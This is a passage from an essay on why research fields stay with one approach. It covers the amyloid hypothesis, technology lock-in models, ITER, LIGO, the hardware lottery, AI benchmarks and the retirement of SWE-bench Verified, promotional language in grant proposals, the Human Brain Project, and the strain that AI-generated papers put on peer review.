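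Later antibodies did clear the plaques. In the main trial of lecanemab, which included 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for patients on a placebo. The difference of 0.45 points is a 27% slower decline, or about five months of decline at the placebo group's rate. In a trial of donanemab with 1,736 people, the difference on the same scale was 0.7 points. American regulators gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and a few patients have died.

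The dispute is now largely about whether this benefit is worth having. Critics say patients and doctors would hardly notice half a point, and often cite estimates that a change must reach one or two points to matter to a patient. Supporters reply that those estimates concern changes in one person, not the average gap between two groups, and that the gap may widen with longer treatment. European regulators rejected lecanemab in July 2024, then supported it in November for patients with a lower genetic risk of side effects.

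The antibodies make the strongest critics' belief that amyloid is irrelevant unlikely to be true, but they don't show that the field divided its money sensibly. Infection or inflammation could contribute more to the disease than amyloid does, and if the field had spent more on those ideas, it might have better drugs by now. But more money would not have guaranteed success. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain by reducing inflammation, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials.

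The last of the three links is therefore the least certain in this case. There is testimony that the field rewarded work for being about amyloid and that researchers responded to those rewards, but nobody can yet say how much sooner a better treatment would have arrived if they hadn't.

### When it is right to persist

Stubbornness is a poor guide to who is right. Copernicus, Crocker and Crile each stubbornly held an unpopular view that later evidence supported. The chemist Joseph Priestley was also stubborn about an unpopular view, the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, but he was wrong. He kept defending it even after Antoine Lavoisier's supporters could point to precise weighings that contradicted it.

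The available evidence is a better guide to whether persistence is reasonable. Priestley rejected tests that could distinguish the phlogiston theory from the oxygen theory. In 1550 no such test existed for the motion of the Earth, because astronomers could adjust the Earth-centered model to fit almost any observation. When no test can decide between two theories, neither the scientists who keep the old one nor the colleagues who disagree with them are ignoring evidence.

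Akerlof and Michaillat's model also gives a field a reason to keep some dissenters, even if most turn out to be wrong. The better paradigm can recover when evidence improves even if only a very small share of professors hold it, but not if none do, because nobody is left to train students in it. Crile's doubts about radical mastectomy eventually mattered because other doctors took them up and ran a trial.

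After 2012, researchers who looked only at drug trials might reasonably have abandoned the amyloid hypothesis, but the field would then have lost the antibodies that later slowed Alzheimer's disease slightly. Persistence was defensible because the genetic evidence was strong and the failed antibodies had not properly tested the hypothesis. It would have been easier to defend if supporters had said in advance how much plaque a drug had to remove, and how early, for its failure to count as evidence against the hypothesis.

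## Facilities, tools and benchmarks that keep a field on one approach

Researchers can stay with an approach because their equipment, software and tests suit it, even if none of their leaders defends it. For example, a physicist who would prefer another kind of fusion reactor may have to work on the kind already available. Lock-in occurs when each researcher would lose more by leaving an approach than by staying with it, even if all of them would gain by leaving together.

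### How a small lead becomes permanent

The standard model of lock-in comes from economics. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined people choosing one at a time, in random order, between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half the people naturally prefer one technology and half the other, and they all keep whatever they choose.

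An invented example applies this to research. Each newcomer to a field gains 10 from the approach she prefers or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of the approach she picks. Earlier users help her because they have written software, trained students and shown reviewers what good work looks like. Someone who studies AI models with sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts, can reuse code that others have posted. For a newcomer who prefers approach B,

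gain from B = 10 + 0.1 × earlier users of B

gain from A = 8 + 0.1 × earlier users of A

At first all newcomers pick their favourite, so the gap between the two approaches drifts up and down like the count of heads minus tails in repeated coin tosses. But if A has 50 users and B has 29, a newcomer who prefers B would gain 12.9 from B and 13 from A, so she joins A. Once one approach leads by more than 20 users, every later newcomer joins it. One approach is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after 441 newcomers on average.

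Which approach takes over depends on luck. If approach A is 7 users ahead early on, perhaps because one of its supporters got a job at a large university, its chance of taking over rises from a half to two thirds.

A field can also settle on the worse of two approaches. Suppose approach A is worth 10 to every newcomer, plus 0.1 for each earlier user, while approach B is worth 8, plus 0.2 for each earlier user. The first newcomer picks A, and so does everyone after her, because A gains value with each user while B stays at 8. The 101st newcomer gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if the first hundred had chosen it.

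A funder can keep the second approach alive cheaply only if it acts early. In the first example, when A leads by 22, a newcomer who prefers B will choose it if offered a bonus of just over 0.2. When A leads by 120, the bonus has to exceed 10. Arthur warns that a subsidy big enough to revive the losing technology may also drive out the winner, which is a problem for a funder who wants both.

Both approaches can survive if the benefit of using the same approach as others stops growing. If only the first 15 users of an approach add to that benefit, it never exceeds 1.5, which isn't enough to overcome a preference worth 2. Popularity can also make a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites are used up. Research may work like this when the first people to use a method take the easy results, which gives later researchers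 a reason to try something else.

The model shows what follows if popularity makes an approach more rewarding, but not whether it does so in any particular field. It also overstates lock-in for researchers who can change approach in mid-career. But expectations can make lock-in worse, according to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Students who expect an approach to win may join it before it has much of a lead.

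### ITER and the cost of leaving a treaty

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a tokamak. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas inside a doughnut-shaped chamber, with the help of a strong electric current through the gas. The main rival magnetic design, the stellarator, does not need that current but requires coils with complicated twisted shapes.

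China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the other members about 9% each. They contribute mostly finished parts. European and Korean manufacturers, for example, make the sections of the steel vessel that surrounds the hot gas. Those sections fit no other machine, so a government that came to prefer a different design, such as the stellarator, could not move its contribution to one.

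The agreement also makes it hard for members to leave. It runs for an initial 35 years, and no member could give notice to withdraw during the first ten. The EU, as host, can't withdraw. Any other member that leaves would lose its part in the experiments and save little money, because it would still owe its share of the construction cost.

ITER's central organisation employs about a thousand people, and many more work for the members' agencies and suppliers. An engineer who has spent fifteen years on tokamak magnets could use some of that knowledge on a stellarator but would have to relearn the rest.

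Past spending on a large project can give a good reason to continue it, though critics often blame the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with a plan because of money that no decision can recover. Suppose a facility has cost 6 billion and needs another 4 billion, while a rival design of equal scientific value would cost 7 billion from scratch. The rival was cheaper at the start, at 7 billion against 10, but finishing the first facility is now cheaper, at 4 billion against 7. A funder who had never made the original mistake would also choose to finish it. If the rival cost only 3 billion, finishing the first facility would be an example of the fallacy.

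These commitments clearly affect what governments and engineers do, but it is much less clear whether they hold back a fusion power plant. Tokamaks had outperformed other magnetic designs for decades when the members signed, so most physicists would probably have chosen one anyway. Other work has also continued alongside ITER. Germany runs a large stellarator, and private investors are paying for several designs. Without ITER, governments might have spent some of its money on stellarators, but they might also have spent it on something other than fusion.

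### The long wait for gravitational waves

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. Physicists built it to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other by a distance hundreds of times smaller than a proton.

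Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed analysis of a laser instrument for detecting gravitational waves in 1972. The US National Science Foundation approved such an instrument, LIGO, in 1990, over the objections of some astronomers who thought it too expensive for such an uncertain result. LIGO's first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found no waves. The foundation still paid for a major upgrade, and on 14 September 2015 the new detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging black holes.

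LIGO looked stalled in 2010. Its scientists had published many papers about noise, lasers and mirrors but had not detected any gravitational waves. A funder that renewed only successful projects would have closed it before its first detection in 2015.

But the foundation could judge LIGO by more than the number of detections. LIGO's scientists could measure the smallest change in length their instrument could detect, and theory roughly predicted how strong the waves should be. The scientists had warned from the beginning that the first detectors might find nothing, and had planned better ones. Reaching the promised sensitivity was therefore a sign that the project was on course, even if the detector found nothing.

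Fusion physicists can measure their distance from the goal better than researchers in most fields. They can work out how close they are to a self-sustaining reaction from how hot and dense their gas is and how long it keeps its heat. But a power plant must also be reliable and affordable, and these measurements are of little use in judging either.

LIGO shows that a field can commit itself to one instrument for decades and still solve its central problem. But it is only one success, and it may be famous partly because other long projects failed. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars, but other groups could not reproduce his results. Funding laser detectors left less money for bar detectors. That loss turned out to be small, but if the bars had been the better idea, physicists would probably describe LIGO as an example of lock-in.

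### The hardware lottery

A whole field can depend on the same general-purpose chips and software, whereas an instrument like LIGO serves one experiment. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this dependence has determined which ideas succeed in AI research. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

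Her main example is deep neural networks, the many-layered learning programs behind most current AI systems. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the field took roughly another two decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Training one means multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic that a computer could do all at once. Ordinary processors of the time carried out complicated instructions one after another and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory.

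Manufacturers had designed graphics processors for video games and film effects, but the chips happened to be good at this arithmetic, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later other researchers solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

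Programming languages also helped people who worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules for a computer to follow. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, which suit logical rules. Anyone who wanted to build a neural network had to struggle with those languages or write much of the program in a more basic one.

Chips can produce the increasing returns that Arthur described. Hooker reports that developing a new generation of chip usually costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and that the investment pays off only if the chip stays in use for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that are already popular, which makes those methods cheaper to run and leads more researchers to choose them. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary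 processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Chip makers now optimise their products for Transformers, the type of network nearly all of these models use, and the essay warns that this could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a method that might be better in the long run. It also presents the counterargument that fast progress often comes from concentrating on whatever runs well today.

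Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Even neural networks needed data as well as suitable hardware. ImageNet, the collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures on which they had their breakthrough, did not exist until 2009, so better chips in 1995 might not have been enough. Like CRISPR, neural networks are also an example that people know because it succeeded, and nobody has a list of good ideas that failed for lack of a suitable chip.

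### Benchmarks as a way into lock-in, and out of it

A benchmark is a shared, scored test set that researchers use to compare methods or AI systems. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace benchmarking in AI to the 1980s. Using interviews, archives and publication data, they argue that benchmarks made the field unusually fast and narrow.

In the early 1980s, AI researchers had many theories of intelligence and no agreed way to choose between them. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had lost patience with computer speech recognition. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which teams would write programs to transcribe a recording they had never heard. The team whose program got the most words right would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

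At the first contest, in 1987, a Carnegie Mellon University team entered a program based on hand-written rules of language. The company BBN entered a statistical program that learned from recordings, an approach many linguists had dismissed as dumb engineering. BBN unexpectedly won by a narrow margin, and the following year the statistical approach won easily against more teams. The contests scored programs by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignores meaning and grammar, but the results settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

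The first AI benchmark broke a lock-in by letting researchers who used a neglected approach win money without first convincing the people who preferred rule-based methods.

For the next two decades, several families of statistical methods were popular in turn. Accuracy mattered most, but reviewers also cared about other qualities. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Later papers mostly replaced it with a table of accuracy scores, with the best in bold. A method that was slightly less accurate but needed a tenth of the data would rank lower in the table, which didn't show the advantage that a learning curve would have shown.

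In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but its developers trained it on graphics processors and made it far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. From 2013, the yearly number of papers on neural networks multiplied, while the number on other methods stayed roughly flat.

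Koch and Peterson think benchmarks encouraged this concentration on one approach. A researcher who needs a record score to publish is safest making a small change to the current best method. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can count on an intellectual breakthrough. But they don't claim that benchmarks were the only cause. Graphics processors, large datasets and the technology companies that could afford both also contributed, and Koch and Peterson's history can't separate the effects. The amount of research on other methods stayed flat while its share of the field fell.

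Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured narrowness better in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, though for datasets rather than methods. They used a public catalogue, Papers With Code, to count how often researchers used each dataset in 133 areas of machine learning, such as face recognition and translation, between 2015 and 2020. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. It is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

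By 2020 the median area scored 0.60 for how concentrated its dataset use was. An area with five datasets would get that score if researchers had used them 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimate that the score rose by 0.113 in five years. The rise was weaker in language tasks, where its size and even its direction depended on the statistical model. Across the whole field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

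Most areas had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but researchers used the new ones less, so a shortage of alternatives doesn't explain the pattern. Only about 7% of image generation papers tested their methods on datasets made for image generation. Arthur's model suggests that researchers stay with a familiar dataset, even when a new one may fit the task better, because they need its years of published scores to show that their methods are an improvement.

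Koch and colleagues note that some concentration is healthy, since methods are hard to compare unless people test them on the same data. They did not measure whether concentration slowed progress in any area. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine learning should value ideas above scores, is more critical. It cites research in which the winning method depended on the choice of test set, and in which random variation between runs was large enough to obscure the reported gains. If that is common, some of the work spent beating records produces no real improvement in methods.

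Defenders of benchmarks can point to the progress of machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend restricting access to test data, because people who repeatedly tune their methods to the same test may learn its quirks. The field advanced even though machine learning researchers posted their test data online.

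AI therefore doesn't clearly support the claim that narrowness stalls a field. Koch and Peterson concede that this narrow approach may be bringing the field closer to its founders' dream of general AI, but they think the field gave up progress on other goals, such as systems that explain their decisions or learn from a few examples. AI looks like a success if the central problem is to build capable machines, and less of one if it is to understand them.

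### How OpenAI left SWE-bench Verified

Fields can also stop relying on a benchmark quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a set of 500 coding problems that soon became the standard test. Each problem is based on a real fault in one of 12 open-source programs. An AI system receives the code and a description of the fault, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The problems came from an older benchmark, after software engineers had checked 1,699 of that benchmark's problems to remove any with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

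OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads on SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

The company had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a second team checked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws:

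| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description. A correct fix that used any other name would fail.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the other problems are sound, a system that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room left to improve.

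OpenAI also found evidence that some models had been trained on the test. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers had probably included them in training data. A higher score might therefore show only that a model had been trained on more of the test.

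In the invented example, a newcomer gains 0.1 from each earlier user. With SWE-bench Verified, newcomers could compare their system with all the earlier ones, but they lost that benefit once scores clustered near the top and partly measured memorization. This suggests that lock-in is weakest when a shared tool stops being useful, even if no clearly better tool exists.

Dropping SWE-bench Verified was also easy, because a company can run its model on a new coding test without retraining its staff or breaking a treaty. OpenAI was unusually well placed to go first because it had published the benchmark and could name a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. A doctoral student who left out SWE-bench Verified scores while everyone else still reported them might have had to explain the omission to reviewers.

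It's uncertain how much the announcement changed. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that developers are moving to the new test as their systems approach the ceiling of older ones, so they might have switched without OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI may have had a competitive motive for discrediting the old test, because contaminated scores can make rival models look better than they are.

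The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has new problems but measures progress in much the same way. Its 731 public problems cover several programming languages, but they still come from the history of existing programs, and automatic tests still mark the answers. OpenAI reports that the leading models' pass rate on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so developers may soon have to switch benchmarks again.

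That is a much smaller change than abandoning an approach that people have trained in and built their careers on. Speech researchers abandoned theirs after 1987, when DARPA began to tie funding to word accuracy, and AI researchers did so after 2012, when graphics processors made large neural networks practical. In both cases, much of the pressure came from outside the field, from a military funder and from consumer demand for video games.

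## Promises made to win funding

Before a government pays for a reactor or a supercomputer, scientists have to promise what the money will achieve, even though they can't know yet. These promises can help keep a central problem open if scientists can use them to win funding and still keep it when they fail to deliver.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising technology* (1993), a doctoral thesis on expectations about new technologies, Van Lente argued that promises turn into requirements. He and Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of technology, described this as a cycle.

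For example, some chemists tell a ministry that a new kind of membrane could halve the cost of making seawater drinkable. The ministry sets up a programme and lists the halved cost as a target in its call for proposals, so every group that wants the money has to work towards it. The groups break the target into smaller ones, such as a coating that resists dirt, and report on those each year. If the cost is still too high when the programme ends, the chemists can narrow the promise, move its date or replace it, and ask for more money. Each round may or may not bring the technology closer to the promise.

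Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise also needs a problem to solve, and that an urgent one works best. In the 1980s, supporters of genetically modified crops presented them as the answer to world hunger. Later they said the crops would also help with global warming and sustainable agriculture. To make their claims credible, molecular biologists also described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little left to offer. Promises can therefore divert money from rival approaches before anyone has compared the results.

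### Promotional language in abstracts and proposals

Nobody has a database of scientists' promises, but several groups have counted the words scientists use to promote their work. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched for 25 positive words, such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". The share of abstracts with at least one of these words rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. The share with negative words rose much less, from 1.3% to 3.2%. Neutral words showed no clear rise, and neither did positive words in published books.

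Language Log, a linguistics blog, pointed out that this method is sensitive to the length of abstracts, because a longer abstract is more likely to include any given word. The criticism is fair, but length can't explain much of the rise. For length alone to produce it, abstracts would have had to become more than nine times longer, and neutral words should have risen too.

In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) measured word frequency per million words in 901,717 abstracts of grant applications that NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They first listed the adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly between those two years. Two of them then read examples of each adjective and classed it as hype if more than 30% of the examples were promotional. They counted a use as promotional if they could delete the word or replace it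 with a neutral one without losing information.

Of the 139 promotional adjectives that remained, 130 had become more common. Together, the 139 gained about 7,000 uses per million words. The use of words for novelty roughly tripled, while the use of words for importance grew by half. Applicants may have had little choice, since NIH now tells them reviewers will score their proposals for significance and innovation.

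The promotional style may also carry over into published papers. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023), the same researchers examined 2,394,480 journal abstracts from NIH-funded work and found that 133 of the 139 adjectives had become more common. These trends correlated with those in the applications. The researchers conclude that scientists learn this style partly when they apply for grants, but a general change in scientific English would produce the same correlation.

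Funded applications alone can't show whether promotional words help to win money. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) included rejected ones in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*. Their sample contained 13,520 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish charity, between 2015 and 2022, as well as 2,649 NIH and 561 National Science Foundation proposals from one American university. For each proposal, they calculated the percentage of words that were on Millar's list.

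In the Danish data, one percentage point more promotional language went with 46% higher odds of funding. This estimate is adjusted for the applicant's age, gender, publications and earlier grants, and for the proposal's style, year and programme. A proposal with the median share of promotional language, 1%, had a predicted 14.8% chance of funding. By the same estimate, a proposal with 2%, which means only 29 more promotional words at average length, would have a chance of about 20%. Across the whole range of promotional language, the predicted chance rose from 11% to 21%. The American proposals showed a similar pattern, though few of them had more than 2% promotional words.

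This is only a correlation, and applicants with good ideas may simply describe them in stronger words. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional language combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but this measure of novelty had no significant relationship with funding, so it is unlikely to explain why these proposals did better. A confident applicant with a good mentor might both write more persuasively and plan better experiments, and publication records would only partly capture these advantages.

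Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms and used a language-analysis program to rate the text before and after. When every promotional word was replaced, around nine in ten of the American proposals were rated less positive. No reviewer read the altered proposals, so this doesn't show that the words change anyone's decision. The researchers call for direct causal tests, such as sending the same proposal to different reviewers with and without its promotional words.

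None of these studies measured promises directly. An applicant can call her method novel and robust without promising any result, and a promise such as "we will have a vaccine by 2030" contains no word on Millar's list. The word counts are good evidence that scientists now promote their work more strongly, and moderate evidence that doing so is associated with success, but they don't show that scientists make or break more promises than they used to.

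### Why a missed promise rarely ends the money

A missed promise is a good reason to stop funding a project if it shows that the plan was unsound, but it can only show this if the promise was specific enough to fail. For example, a funder might think a project is as likely to be sound as unsound. If a sound project has a 60% chance of reaching a certain milestone on time and an unsound one has a 10% chance, missing the milestone lowers the chance that the project is sound from 50% to 31%, and the funder might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. If the milestone is so vague that any project could claim to have reached it, the funder learns nothing about whether the project is sound.

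Broad promises usually go untested. In 2004 an American official said that nanotechnology could feed the hungry, eradicate diseases and help the blind to see, and that trying to halt its progress would therefore be unethical. Joly quotes this as an example of a promise that is hard to check. Narrower promises sometimes fail publicly, which can reduce confidence in the wider field. When gene therapy disappointed in its early years, the American drug regulator was among those who reassessed the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

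Officials who have backed a promise also have reasons to keep funding it. Stopping would mean admitting a mistake, and people whose jobs depend on the programme would object. Joly notes that an agency which promotes a technology can find it hard to protect the public interest once concerns arise. If a project is productive, officials can easily justify continuing it by pointing to its papers, software and trained students. Most of this work may be good, which makes it harder to tell officials that the project has failed.

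A missed promise does not prove dishonesty. Suppose a device will take ten years to build, and five teams honestly estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years. A funder who picks the fastest plan will choose the team that said six, and that team will finish four years late because the competition favored the most optimistic estimate. A funder who knows this should expect some delay, and cancelling every late project would be a mistake.

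### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to simulate the human brain in a computer. He argued, among other things, that two billion people suffer from mental disorders and that doctors had found most of the drugs for these disorders by trial and error. In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project with a budget of about a billion euros. According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, its goal was to simulate the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023.

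Many neuroscientists thought this far-fetched, because so little was known about how brain cells are connected and what they do together. The dispute became public in 2014, when Markram and the two other members of the executive committee changed the project's focus and removed cognition research from its core. A network of 18 laboratories left and 150 scientists signed a protest letter, according to Science Times (2023). The signatories asked the Commission to review the project's science and management.

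Mediators largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project dissolved the three-person committee and shifted its emphasis from simulating a whole brain to building digital tools for brain researchers. Upper management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

The project's publications kept coming throughout. The totals in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* give the following monthly rates:

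| Phase | Publications | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | 370 | 12 |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | 704 | 29 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | 837 | 35 |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | 1,209 | 29 |

The monthly publication rate more than doubled after the first phase. Large projects usually publish little while they are hiring people and buying equipment, so the reorganisation may have had nothing to do with the increase. But someone who judged the project by its publications would have thought it was going well during the years it moved away from its best-known goal.

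The project ended in September 2023 without a simulation of the whole human brain. It had involved 155 institutions in 19 countries and cost 607 million euros, including contributions from its partners. EBRAINS, the organisation that continues the project's work, announced in *Independent expert report* that outside experts had praised the project's digital brain atlases, simulation platforms and research on computers modelled on the brain. The European Commission also credits the project with technology that gives blind people a degree of sight. Both organisations have an interest in calling the project a success. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports criticism that the project's output became "fragmented".

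These accounts can all be true, because a project can miss its goal and still do good research. It is harder to judge whether the Commission should have stopped paying in 2014. By then it had good reason to doubt the simulation, but the reorganised project had different aims, and the brain atlases may have been worth the money. Settling this would require estimating what neuroscientists would have done with 600 million euros in ordinary grants, which nobody can observe.

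Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project* puts the final spending at around 600 million euros, compared with the billion announced at the launch. Announced budgets for large research programmes often include money that partners have yet to commit, so the difference may not be a penalty for the missed promise.

The Human Brain Project shows that a bold promise can win funding despite experts' doubts, and that a funder can replace the promise instead of ending the project. It is weaker evidence that promises hold back a field, because most neuroscientists had never treated the project's central aim, simulating a brain, as the central problem of their field.

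### Does disappointment come before success?

People who defend a disappointing technology often appeal to the hype cycle, a curve drawn by the consulting firm Gartner. Expectations shoot up after a breakthrough, peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presents the curve as a way to separate hype from reality and help companies decide when to adopt a technology.

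If every technology followed this curve, a missed promise would be no reason to stop funding, because disappointment would be a normal stage that funders only had to wait out. Joly objects that this view makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for the promises that caused it, and people learn little from them.

*Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine) compares internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and finds that their patterns of hype varied a lot. Internet telephony became an ordinary product within a few years. Gene therapy fits Gartner's hype curve fairly well, since a volunteer's death in 1999 set the field back badly and regulators have since approved several treatments. In 1986, physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures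 than earlier materials, amid talk of levitating trains and power lines that waste no energy. Almost forty years later they still have mostly specialised uses, though some fusion companies now build magnets from them.

Three cases can't show how often technologies recover, but they are enough to show that not all follow the same path. The curve is very hard to test because it has no fixed length for each stage or fixed size for the fall in expectations, so almost any rise and fall will fit it afterwards. People also tend to forget the technologies that never recovered.

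A funder with a disappointing project can learn more from the long history of one technology, including the years when few people were excited about it, than from a general curve of excitement and disappointment. *Biomass boom or bubble?* traces such a history for advanced biomass gasification, which turns plant material into gas for fuel, to see where expectations come from and how they disappear. Most fields probably go through periods of excitement and disappointment, but disappointment now is no evidence that success will follow.

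### What promises make possible

Some good technologies would never get started without promises. A new technology usually performs badly at first, so nobody would invest in it for what it can already do. Many also need several organisations to invest at once. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe promises as a way to coordinate the investors' expectations.

Suppose a fusion power plant needs investment from a magnet maker, an engineering firm and an electricity company. Each must invest 10 million euros, and gets back 15 million if the other two also invest but nothing otherwise. If the magnet maker thinks each of the others has a 60% chance of investing, independently, the chance that both will is 36%. Its expected return is then 5.4 million euros, so it does not invest. If a convincing public promise raises each chance to 90%, its expected return rises to about 12.2 million and it invests.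 The other two companies reason in the same way. The promise can therefore help bring about what it predicts, even though the technology has not changed.

Moore's law worked partly as a promise. Chip companies came to treat it as a target, and designers and equipment makers could plan years ahead because each expected the others to keep up, which they did for decades. LIGO's physicists also kept their promise to detect gravitational waves. Some AI companies have set dates for their promises about alignment, so outsiders can at least check whether they keep them.

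A promise that gets investors to back the same technology can lead them to the wrong one, or leave too little money for anything else. Joly's example is agricultural research, where investment in genetically modified crops shut out work on ecological farming methods. He doesn't claim to know that those methods would have done better.

Joly prefers approaches such as open-source software, where many people improve a shared product without first agreeing on one grand vision of the future. He admits that this can be slow and that many users wait for others to do the work. This approach also suits software better than fusion, because everyone benefits when a volunteer fixes one fault in a program, but a partly built power plant produces no electricity.

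## Cheap automated papers and overloaded peer review

Most of the incentives described so far developed when every paper took weeks or months of work. That limited how many weak papers a scientist could write, however well her employer rewarded them. AI systems can now run experiments, analyse the results and write the manuscript, so a researcher can produce a plausible paper in less time than a reviewer needs to check it. The author gets the credit if a conference accepts the paper, while unpaid reviewers do most of the work of checking it.

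Scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review. The number it received each month doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to The Insider (2026). September 2026 was a record month. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) gives a smaller rise of 30% for the first nine months of the year compared with the same months of 2025. On 1 October arXiv began to limit each submitter to two papers a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time.

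### The load at one conference

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which send papers to reviewers as journals do. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to ICLR (2026). That is about four reviews per paper and four per reviewer. If each review took five hours of careful work, the reviewers spent about 380,000 hours in total, or roughly 200 years of full-time work.

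Even simple checks took a lot of labour. The organisers used software to look for references to papers that don't exist, a common mistake of language models. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people had to look at each paper it flagged.

The previous year's meeting had 11,672 submissions, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) predicts more than 60,000 for 2027. At the 2026 rates, 60,000 papers would need about 55,000 reviewers, three times as many as in 2026.

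New papers don't always bring new reviewers. The ICLR organisers report that about 20% of the conference's 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. They rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. They complain of "paper-shaped objects" that AI produces for people who can't verify the claims in them. But they also say that many papers in this group were excellent, and that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do much of the research.

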